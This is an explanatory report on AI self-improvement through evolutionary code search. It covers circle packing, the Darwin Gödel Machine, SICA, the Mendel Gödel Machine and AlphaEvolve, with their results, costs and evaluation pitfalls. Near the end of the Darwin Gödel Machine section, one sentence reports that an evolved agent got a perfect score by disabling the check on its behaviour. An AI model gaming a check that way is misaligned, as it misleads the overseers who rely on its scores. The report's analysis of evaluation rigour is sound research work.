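# Can current foundation models improve themselves through evolutionary search and code generation?

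## What self-improvement by searching over code means

In self-improvement by searching over code, an AI system writes variants of a program, runs them, scores them with an automatic procedure called the evaluator, and builds further variants on the ones that score well. The program can be a solution to an outside problem, such as a geometric construction, or part of the AI system doing the search. In current versions, a foundation model writes the variants. Foundation models are large pretrained models, and those used here are mostly language models that produce code.

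Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues reserve the term for systems whose gains make them better at producing later gains, and they point out that repeated optimization alone does not establish this. A system can raise its score on a task for a hundred rounds without changing how it finds improvements. Much of the disagreement about current systems comes from this distinction.

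### One loop on one problem

A small geometry problem shows the mechanics. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. In the notation of *Escher-Loop* (2026), one of many papers that use the problem, circle $i$ has centre $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, and a valid packing satisfies

$$r_i \le \min(x_i,\; 1 - x_i,\; y_i,\; 1 - y_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert \ge r_i + r_j \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

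The score is $\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i$. The search evolves a short Python program that returns the 26 centres, the 26 radii and their sum, so changing one line can move every circle. The evaluator runs the program, checks the inequalities and adds up the radii.

One round of the search goes like this:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, the store of earlier programs. High scorers come up more often, but most selection rules leave weaker programs some chance.
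2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the parent's score, any error messages and a set of instructions.
3. The model answers with a changed program, either as an edit to the parent or as a full rewrite.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

In the simplest versions, the model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the search runs. It has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the prompt contains, so the archive holds all the progress the search has made.

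The instructions can contain a good deal of human knowledge. The prompt printed in *SeaEvo* (2026) casts the model as an expert in circle packing and gives an earlier system's result, 2.635. It includes hints that dense regions tend towards hexagonal patterns, that edges make a square harder to fill than open space, and that perfect symmetry may not be best. It also calls for an explicit construction rather than a program that searches for one.

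Here is a made-up run of three generations. The scores of programs A and B follow from the geometry, and the others are invented.

| Generation | Program | Parent | What the program does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | Fills 26 cells of a six-by-six grid with equal circles | 2.167 |
| 1 | B | A | Uses a five-by-five grid of larger circles and fits a small 26th into a gap | 2.541 |
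| 1 | C | A | Staggers the rows and gives the circles unequal radii | 2.498 |
| 2 | D | B | Enlarges the small circle without moving its neighbours | invalid (overlap) |
| 3 | E | C | Starts from the staggered rows, then nudges all centres and radii numerically | 2.621 |

The best program descends from C, which was never in the lead. A search that built only on the current best would have stayed with B, whose tidy grid leaves little room for small improvements. Avoiding this is the usual reason for keeping an archive. The instructions also matter a lot. *SeaEvo*'s instructions favor explicit constructions, which would have steered the model away from E.

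The real scores are very close. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists 2.634 as the best value before these systems. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system of 2025, raised it to 2.63586276, and ShinkaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, raised it to 2.635983283. The total improvement is less than 0.1%. With differences this small, the evaluator's exact rules matter. AlphaEvolve's check allows no overlap, while ShinkaEvolve's headline figure comes from a check with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$. Packomania, a website that keeps packing records, lists 2.635983084919 for 26 circles, slightly below the ShinkaEvolve figure, and the tolerance is large enough to account for the difference.

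Circle packing also doesn't need a language model. Weeks after the AlphaEvolve announcement, a German team wrote several of its problems, including circle packing, as inputs for FICO Xpress, a commercial optimization solver, and beat AlphaEvolve's results, according to Research-Campus MODAL's *Team Sets New Records in Mathematical Optimization with FICO Xpress*. *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) examines how far off-the-shelf solvers can match such discoveries. So circle packing illustrates the loop well, but a high score on it is weak evidence that the loop was necessary.

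### From random mutation to written edits

Genetic programming, the classical method of evolving programs, long predates language models. It starts with a population of programs, alters them at random and keeps those that score well, but nearly every random change to a working program breaks it. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes the crudest case, mutating individual characters, where the number of possible changes grows very quickly. A program of 1,000 characters drawn from 95 printable symbols allows 94,000 single substitutions and about 4.4 billion pairs of them, and hardly any of the resulting programs would run. Genetic programming usually swaps whole expressions instead, which keeps the program syntactically valid, but it still chooses the new expressions at random.

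The idea of letting a language model write the change goes back to *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman and colleagues. Code collections on the internet include programmers' successive edits, so a model trained on them can approximate the change a person would be likely to make next. Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on such edits and the short messages that programmers attach to them. To mutate a program, they gave the model the code and a message picked at random from a fixed list of vague ones, like "made changes to the code", and the model wrote the edit.

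One experiment compared a language model's edits with random mutation at repairing a function that reports the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). The function contained up to five planted bugs. With all five present, random mutation never repaired it in 100,000 trials, while the model's edits sometimes did. Five coordinated changes are very unlikely to occur by chance, but a model that has seen many parity functions can make them in one step.

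In their main experiment, the same operator ran inside MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by kind and keeps the best of each. It produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that each build a simulated walking robot. Current systems run the same cycle of selecting, mutating, scoring and storing, but they use much stronger models and include the parent's results in the prompt. The 2022 operator got only a vague message. Imitating human edits gives the model an advantage, but also biases it toward changes a human might have tried.

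### The Gödel machine, and why tests replaced proofs

Nothing in the loop so far requires the evolving program to be separate from the program that runs the search. The cleanest account of a system that rewrites itself comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. It is a theoretical design. The initial software $p$ has two parts: a problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher holds axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs, and the software $p$ itself. It also holds a formal measure of success, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime $T$:

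$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right].$$

Here $t$ is the present time, $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the current state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ represents the possibly unknown probabilities that govern how the environment reacts.

The searcher works through pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. When it finds a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving $p$ as it is includes the value of continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that waiting would yield less utility. Schmidhuber derives from this that each self-change is globally optimal relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial proof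 search.

Schmidhuber notes that the machine must skip improvements it cannot prove to be improvements, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. With finite time, the machine must also skip those it cannot prove soon enough. He replies that humans could not do much either where no proof exists.

This reply doesn't help an engineer much, because engineers often adopt changes that nobody can prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool, such as a test runner, to a coding agent. The effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. The tool would be expected to help, but one tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. No known axioms let anyone derive how a particular language model will react to a new tool, so current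 systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, test the change on a benchmark.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that tested self-modifications empirically and undid any that were not followed by faster reward. He ranked this method below proof because it only measures past usefulness. Proof also had a practical advantage, since testing a behaviour's value over a whole lifetime takes a whole lifetime. A benchmark replaces that lifetime with a test that takes an hour or a day, but it guarantees nothing beyond its own tasks. A search that climbs by test scores can also get stuck at a local peak, which is another reason for the archive.

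### Four things that may change

Reports of "self-improving" systems cover quite different objects of change.

The search can improve a program outside the system that runs it. In circle packing, for example, it improves a packing program, while the model, prompts and selection rule stay the same. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts AlphaEvolve's search over algorithms in this category and counts it as solving a task, since the result need not change how the system handles the next task.

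The **scaffold**, which many papers call the "harness", is the code around a model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Zhou and colleagues divide it into assets, such as stored memories and skills, and architecture, such as the order of steps or how several agents share work. A better scaffold can raise an agent's score without any change to the model.

The **improver**, which some papers call the meta agent, is the part that proposes and makes changes. In circle packing, it consists of the model plus the instructions and procedure for prompting it. *Hyperagents* (2026) compares a system that can rewrite its improver with a version that keeps the initial one for the entire run. When a coding agent edits its own source code, the scaffold and improver overlap, because the code that solves programming tasks also writes the next version.

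Changing the model's weights requires training, which takes far more compute than editing a prompt or a Python file. Lehman and colleagues did a little of this in 2022, when they fine-tuned the model they used to mutate programs. Most later systems don't change the weights.

What a search can reach depends partly on whether it can change the model itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formally treats the code and archive of a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine as the part that can change, and the frozen model's answers and the benchmark's feedback as outside resources. Rewriting the code can make better use of those resources without adding to them. Zhou and colleagues note that a deeper intervention affects more of an agent's decisions and is harder to reverse, but isn't guaranteed to help more.

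### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Even when it is clear what changed, "the system improves itself" can have different meanings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (October 2026), which checks published studies against their own claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | A gain on held-out tasks at equal evaluation budget, with a grader independent of the one that guided the search | A higher score on the tasks that guided the search |
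| Accumulation | Performance rises over the retained rounds | Independent scores for each retained round on a fixed set of tasks | A single check at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when run again | At least two full reruns, with the variation between them | Repeated scoring of one evolved system |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final product, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
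| Compounding | Gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

Held-out tasks are tasks that played no part in choosing among candidates. Chen and colleagues show why they are required with a simple calculation. Suppose that no proposal is any better than the starting system, that each score contains independent random error, and that the loop accepts any proposal that beats the current best score. After $N$ proposals, it will on average have accepted $\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} 1/i$ of them, which is 2.9 for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spurious gain after 99 proposals averages $2.51\sigma$. This problem affects a coding agent scored on a sample of software tasks, but it largely doesn't affect circle packing, where the score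 is exact and the packing itself is the goal.

The most important distinction for recursion is between repeatability and a better improver. A system can satisfy the claims of a better product, accumulation and repeatability even if its improver never changes. The made-up run above went from 2.167 to 2.621 while the model, instructions and selection rule stayed the same.

A swap test checks the improver directly. It gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Write $g(s, I)$ for the expected gain, measured independently of the search, when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. The later improver is better at $s$ if

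$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}}).$$

An ordinary run cannot show whether the improver has become better, because the system and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver raises the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If a run pairs the early improver with the first system and the late improver with the second, the late improver looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. An excellent improver can also look worse than it is, because it makes only small gains on a system that is already close to its highest possible score.

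*Hyperagents* compares an editable improver with a fixed one to test whether letting the improver change improves results over a full run. The two versions go through different intermediate systems, so the comparison does not isolate how well the later improver performs from a common starting point. The swap test does, provided that the improver can be moved from one system to another. This is easy when the improver is a separate module, but awkward when the same files contain both the improver and the agent's task-solving code.

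Whether today's models are enough for recursive self-improvement depends partly on which of these claims is meant. Optimists think that existing foundation models, mutation and selection, and the ability to write code already suffice, and that the remaining work is mostly to run the search for longer and on more of the system. More cautious observers think these suffice only within limits set by people, who build the evaluator, choose the tasks and decide what the search may change. Sceptics think that a necessary component is missing and that more search with the existing ones will not supply it.

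## The case that current models already suffice

The optimistic argument starts from the observation that an agent's scaffold is ordinary software. It sits in a code repository, usually in Python, and a program that can edit repositories can edit that one too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A scaffold is code, and a general-purpose programming language can express any scaffold that a computer can run.
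2. Existing foundation models can read, write and debug code in real repositories.
3. Nobody has to prove that a change will help, because running the changed agent on a benchmark provides evidence.
4. Editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

If all four premises hold, the loop can run on current models. Without the last one, the loop would only tune a scaffold automatically, which is not recursive self-improvement.

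Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine around programming because coding tasks measure a skill at least close to the one an agent needs to edit itself. Earlier systems had often separated the agent that does the work from the agent that redesigns it. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, a fixed agent wrote new agents for other tasks, and nothing it wrote made it a better designer. A system that edits itself but works on reading comprehension has a similar problem, since improving at that task need not make it a better programmer.

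Richard Socher summarizes the argument as "AI is code, and AI can code" in Amazon's July 2026 press release, *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI*. Socher runs Recursive, a company trying to build self-improving superintelligence and automate scientific discovery. He also predicted that the advantage of the company's automated research over human work "will compound". Investors have put $650 million into the company, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, is one of Recursive's founders.

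Supporters differ in how much they claim for today's models. Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose researchers co-wrote the paper, makes the boldest claim, writing in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system's better performance on coding challenges "means it has also gotten better at improving itself". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company has since opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune calls self-improving AI inevitable and expects its benefits to outweigh its considerable dangers, but he is predicting what people will eventually build. Zhang and colleagues suspect that further progress will take better reasoning and more efficient use of compute. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that existing models are enough to start the loop and that better ones will speed it up.

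Sakana AI also argues that learned systems have tended to overtake hand-designed ones, and that people still design most scaffolds by hand. This is a decent reason to expect automated scaffold design to overtake hand design eventually, but it doesn't show whether a better scaffold is enough or whether the model has to change too.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known experiment behind the argument starts with one deliberately simple agent, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them entirely.

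The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, each checked by people to confirm it can be solved. The agent gets the repository and a description of the problem, and its patch is checked with hidden tests. Other experiments use Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises in six languages. In those experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini attempts the tasks, while Claude still edits the agent.

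Each iteration starts by picking a parent from the archive. If agent $i$ has solved a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The formula favours high scores but discounts agents that already have many children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to branch from the weaker agent. A childless agent at 20% gets only 0.047, and would overtake the 50% agent once that one had ten children. No archived agent has a zero chance unless its score is perfect.

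Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a task that the parent failed. It reads the parent's source code and the record of the task, including the log of the attempt, the patch, the hidden tests and their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix that only helps with one repository, and to write it like a feature request to a software engineer. The prompt also includes advice from the researchers, such as not to force the agent to use particular tools.

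Agents never see the hidden tests while they solve tasks, but showing those tests to o1 could let answers leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized answers.

The parent then carries out the request as it would any programming task, except that the repository is its own source code. The result is a child agent, which goes through up to three stages of testing:

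- Ten SWE-bench tasks check whether the child can still edit code at all. If it can't, the system discards it.
- A child that passes gets 50 more tasks, for a total of 60.
- A child that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.

The staging saves money, because testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. It also means most scores come from small samples. A score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. The 200 tasks aren't very diverse either, because they come from three Python projects, and about three quarters come from just one, the web framework Django.

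Every child that can still edit code enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

### What 80 iterations produced

The best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1 solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. It was then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The search thus roughly matched a good hand-built scaffold but fell short of the best closed-source systems.

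On Polyglot, the agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The initial agent did about equally well on both, but the gain was smaller on the full benchmark, at 16.5 points compared with 24.0. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the score on the other tasks alone might be slightly lower than 30.7%.

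The changes were practical. One descendant replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one exact passage of text for another and returns an error if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents built on this change. The final agent can edit files more precisely, rejects patches that only touch test files, takes its earlier attempts into account, and produces several candidate patches for a model to choose from. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so keeping weaker agents in the archive helped.

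The run shows that models can find and implement useful scaffold improvements without a person choosing them, which is most of what is needed to support the first three premises. It doesn't show that models can find improvements that engineers couldn't, because the result only matches a hand-built agent.

Testing the claim that better coding improves self-editing requires a comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran two main ablations, each with one component of the system removed, and a third version that chose parents more greedily.

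| Version | Who edits what | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children that can still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Each selected parent edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No self-improvement | The initial agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | The latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

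When the initial agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so roughly two thirds of the improvement didn't require the improver to change. Self-editing added the other 11 points, which is the experiment's main evidence for recursion. The archive mattered more than self-editing, since without it the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, even though its agents could still edit themselves.

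The last column comes closest to measuring editing skill directly. Of 80 children, 41 could still edit code in the full system, compared with 26 when the initial agent made every edit. But the version without an archive also produced only 26, so self-editing alone didn't raise the rate.

The gaps are large enough to take seriously, though probably less certain than they look in the table. On Polyglot, the gap between 38.0% and 28.0% is five tasks. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues report no spread for the ablations or for SWE-bench.

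### Do the gains survive a change of model or task?

Zhang and colleagues moved the finished agents to new settings, without further search, to test whether the search had merely fitted the scaffold to one model and one benchmark. If it had, the optimists' case would have little support.

| Search ran on | Test | Model solving the test tasks | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
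| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is the best evidence in the paper that the search found something general. The agent saw no Polyglot tasks during its evolution but scored within two points of the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the initial scaffold, and most of its extra ability showed only once it had better tools.

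Zhang and colleagues also ran the search using only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as one trained on all the languages.

The results in the last two rows are much weaker. The scaffold from the Polyglot search more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised either Claude model's score by little more than a point. It may have mostly made up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and Claude didn't. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the initial agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole search had achieved. Waiting for a better model can therefore be a strong alternative to evolving the scaffold.

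### What a run costs

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000. Testing probably accounts for most of that cost, since running 41 working agents on 60 tasks each, at $350 per agent, comes to more than $14,000. The two main ablations cost about $10,000 each because they produced fewer working agents, so fewer went on to the expensive stages. The comparison in the table therefore controls for the number of iterations but not for spending.

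Zhang and colleagues answer that an expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls, and that paying people to build scaffolds by hand also costs money. They also expect falling prices and better models to make such searches cheaper. Their first argument depends on the system continuing to improve, and 80 iterations are too few to establish that it will. Sakana AI writes that Darwin Gödel Machines improve as they get more compute, but Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of longer runs as an open question.

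### A simpler design: always edit the best agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a simpler system built at about the same time that reaches similar scores. SICA keeps earlier versions and their results for reference, but the best version so far always makes the next edit, and the system doesn't branch from weaker versions.

"Best" includes speed and price. For each problem, SICA computes a utility from the score $p$ (between 0 and 1), the cost $c$ in dollars and the time $t$ in seconds:

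$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

The utility halves if the agent runs out of time after 300 seconds. With these weights, finishing 100 seconds sooner raises the utility as much as gaining about 17 points of accuracy.

Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA raised its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified from 17% to 53%. It wrote itself better file-editing tools and, at iteration 9, a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined by parsing the program. Its score fluctuated, from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14, and ended at 51%. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, so the exact figure of 53% is unreliable, but the rise from 17% to around 50% is far too large to be noise.

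However, Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit held down the initial score, and that much of the early improvement came from editing files faster. An agent that runs out of time looks less capable than its model is, so a faster editing tool is enough to reveal ability the model already had.

They also found that self-editing hardly helped on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79%, while the initial agent, which used o3-mini as a helper, averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. This narrows the optimistic argument, because rewriting the code around a model helps when that code is the bottleneck, as in long tasks with many files and tools, but helps much less when the outcome depends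 on the model's own reasoning.

SICA's ideas were also often unoriginal, and early ones shaped later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea tended to produce variations on it. More iterations might not fix this. In the ablation table, the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which imitates SICA's rule for choosing parents, scored 39.7%, against 50.0% for the full version. This suggests that branching more widely helps.

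### The Mendel Gödel Machine

More recent work has tried to make each edit better informed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single failed task prompts each change, although the archive holds records of many agents on many tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, put those records to use. Their system, published in August, keeps the search procedure of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an intermediate successor that favours parents whose descendants do well, and changes what the editing agent gets to see. It chooses among three kinds of edit:

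- Clonal mutation is the familiar method. The agent studies one failed attempt and edits itself.
- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent its own attempts at two different tasks and has it look for a pattern. A fault that turns up in both is more likely to lie in the scaffold than in the details of one task.
- Cross-lineage hybridization shows the agent how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. The agent doesn't copy the other's code, but tries to reproduce the useful behaviour in its own.

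The comparisons need no extra testing because they reuse attempts already in the archive. To make more comparisons possible, the system prioritizes testing agents on tasks that another agent has failed.

A simple model shows why this could help. Suppose an agent has $L$ features, $d$ of which are wrong, and each task requires $k$ randomly chosen features to be right. The chance of solving a task is $((L-d)/L)^k$. After one failure, the editor knows only that at least one of $k$ features is wrong. If two failures share a cause, the cause must be a feature that both tasks require. For example, if only one feature is wrong and two failed tasks each require five features, two of them shared, a random guess between the shared features finds the wrong one half the time, compared with one time in five after a single failure.

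Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume that the comparison is sound. Their simulations also take the size of the advantage as an input, and when it is zero, the new system does about as well as its predecessor. The theory therefore shows the benefit of better diagnosis, but experiments are needed to test whether language models actually diagnose better from pairs of attempts.

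In those experiments, both systems started from the same agent, ran on the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The last three rows below give results for the finished agents in settings that the search did not use.

| Test | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
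| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, same scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The Polyglot result is the most encouraging one for optimists. Liu and colleagues report 93.3% on the complete benchmark, so the score did not drop when the test went beyond the 60-task sample. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. The agent also improved on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which contain harder problems and other programming languages, and this suggests that it learned more than how to pass Polyglot. The editing model never saw hidden tests or their results, so a worry about the Darwin Gödel Machine does not apply here.

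The advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, it is three tasks out of 60. In the Polyglot ablations, the system without cross-lineage hybridization oddly scored 74.6%, lower than the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which lacks both new kinds of edit. Either reaction-norm mutation lowers the score when used alone, or results vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs.

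Starting scores have also risen. The Darwin Gödel Machine began at 20.0% on SWE-bench in 2025 and gained 30 points, whereas the Mendel Gödel Machine began at 68.3% and gained 10. The initial agents and budgets differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits a concern Zhang and colleagues raise themselves, that simpler scaffolds do well on existing coding benchmarks as models improve. They reply that a model can't absorb features such as external memory, parallel workflows and outside checks of its work, and that harder tasks will still need them.

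### What stayed fixed

The builders of these systems are open about how much of the loop the agents couldn't change. The model's weights stayed the same in all three, and Zhang and colleagues say this makes their system depend on the abilities of the underlying model. Robeyns and colleagues also see limits to what scaffold changes alone can achieve. Liu and colleagues point out that good evidence doesn't guarantee a good edit, because a language model still has to find the cause of a failure and write the fix.

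The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change the archive rules or the way the search picks parents. Those rules are code, so in principle an agent could edit them, and *Hyperagents* later allowed more of the improvement procedure to change. Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed because testing a new selection rule takes an entire search, whereas testing a new editing tool takes a few dozen tasks. Keeping them fixed complicates the optimistic argument, because the ablations suggest that the archive, which people designed, contributed more than self-editing did.

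The diagnosis step also stayed the same. The agents got better at carrying out feature requests, but the same o1 model with the same prompt decided what to request. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to agents diagnosing themselves. SICA's agents do choose their own changes, though coming up with good ideas was one of their main difficulties.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues call it "a key assumption" that coding benchmark scores reflect the ability to self-improve. Fixing a bug in Django resembles adding a tool to an agent, but it doesn't require working out what the agent lacks. A score can also mislead more directly, as when one of their agents got a perfect result by disabling the check on its behaviour.

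Supporters would address most of these limits by having the system improve more of itself. Zhang and colleagues and Sakana AI both want future versions to improve the training of the model itself. Recursive has begun with AI research. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. The company reports that the system achieved record results in training small language models and in speeding up code for graphics processors. Socher himself sets a stricter standard for recursion. In a May 2026 interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he said that using AI to make something else better, even another machine-learning system, is "just improvement". By that standard, a faster way to train a small model isn't recursion in itself.

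## The case for real but bounded gains under human-built evaluators

What Socher calls "just improvement" is already in commercial use. Google assigns jobs in its data centres partly by a rule found through evolutionary search, and since July 2026 any Google Cloud customer can use the search system, AlphaEvolve. Cautious observers accept these successes and point out that in each case people chose the problem, wrote a program to score solutions, and marked the code that the search could change. On this view, evolutionary search works wherever people can supply a fast, reliable evaluator, but its gains stay within the problem they define.

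A language model's suggestions are often wrong, but the search still works because running the code exposes the bad ones. However, improvements that the evaluator doesn't measure don't raise a program's score, even if they might be useful elsewhere. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which people define what to achieve and the system works out how. The paper names the need for an automatic evaluator as the main limitation, since it rules out problems that require experiments by hand.

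### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It evolved a single Python function that either built a mathematical object or served as a rule of thumb inside a larger algorithm. The company's announcement of the later system, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls the earlier work the first demonstration that code written by language models could help discover provably correct results on an open scientific problem. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

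| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving code | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available, with clear benefits |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel on specialized chips |
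| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results and background material |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The third and fourth rows are connected. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 330,000 hours, and 3,000 tests of 100 hours take 300,000. The hours aren't equivalent, because the newer system may use many faster chips, but when a model makes better proposals, the search needs fewer of them and can test each one more thoroughly. How fast an evaluator must be therefore depends on the model, and better models should extend the method to problems with slower tests, although someone still has to write the test.

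### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which can return several scores. Special comments mark the blocks of the program that may evolve, and everything else stays fixed. The starting code in those blocks has to run but can be very crude, such as functions that return constants. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the blocks contain an image classifier and its training settings, and the evaluator sits outside them, so the search can improve the classifier but can't change how it is graded.

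The prompt sampler then assembles the model's instructions. It includes one program to improve, several others as inspiration, and their scores. In the illustration, one earlier classifier has an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one 86.2%. Users can add equations, research papers or advice, and can have the sampler vary the wording at random to get more varied proposals. A language model can also write additional instructions, which evolve in a separate database. This feature changes part of the improver during the run, so the search can alter more than the marked blocks.

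Two models write the proposals. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many ideas, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. A model normally outputs a diff, which lists passages to find in the current program and their replacements. For the image classifier, one diff adds layers to the network and changes the training method to discourage large weights. Diffs let the model change a few lines of a long file without reproducing the rest. For short programs, it can rewrite the whole block.

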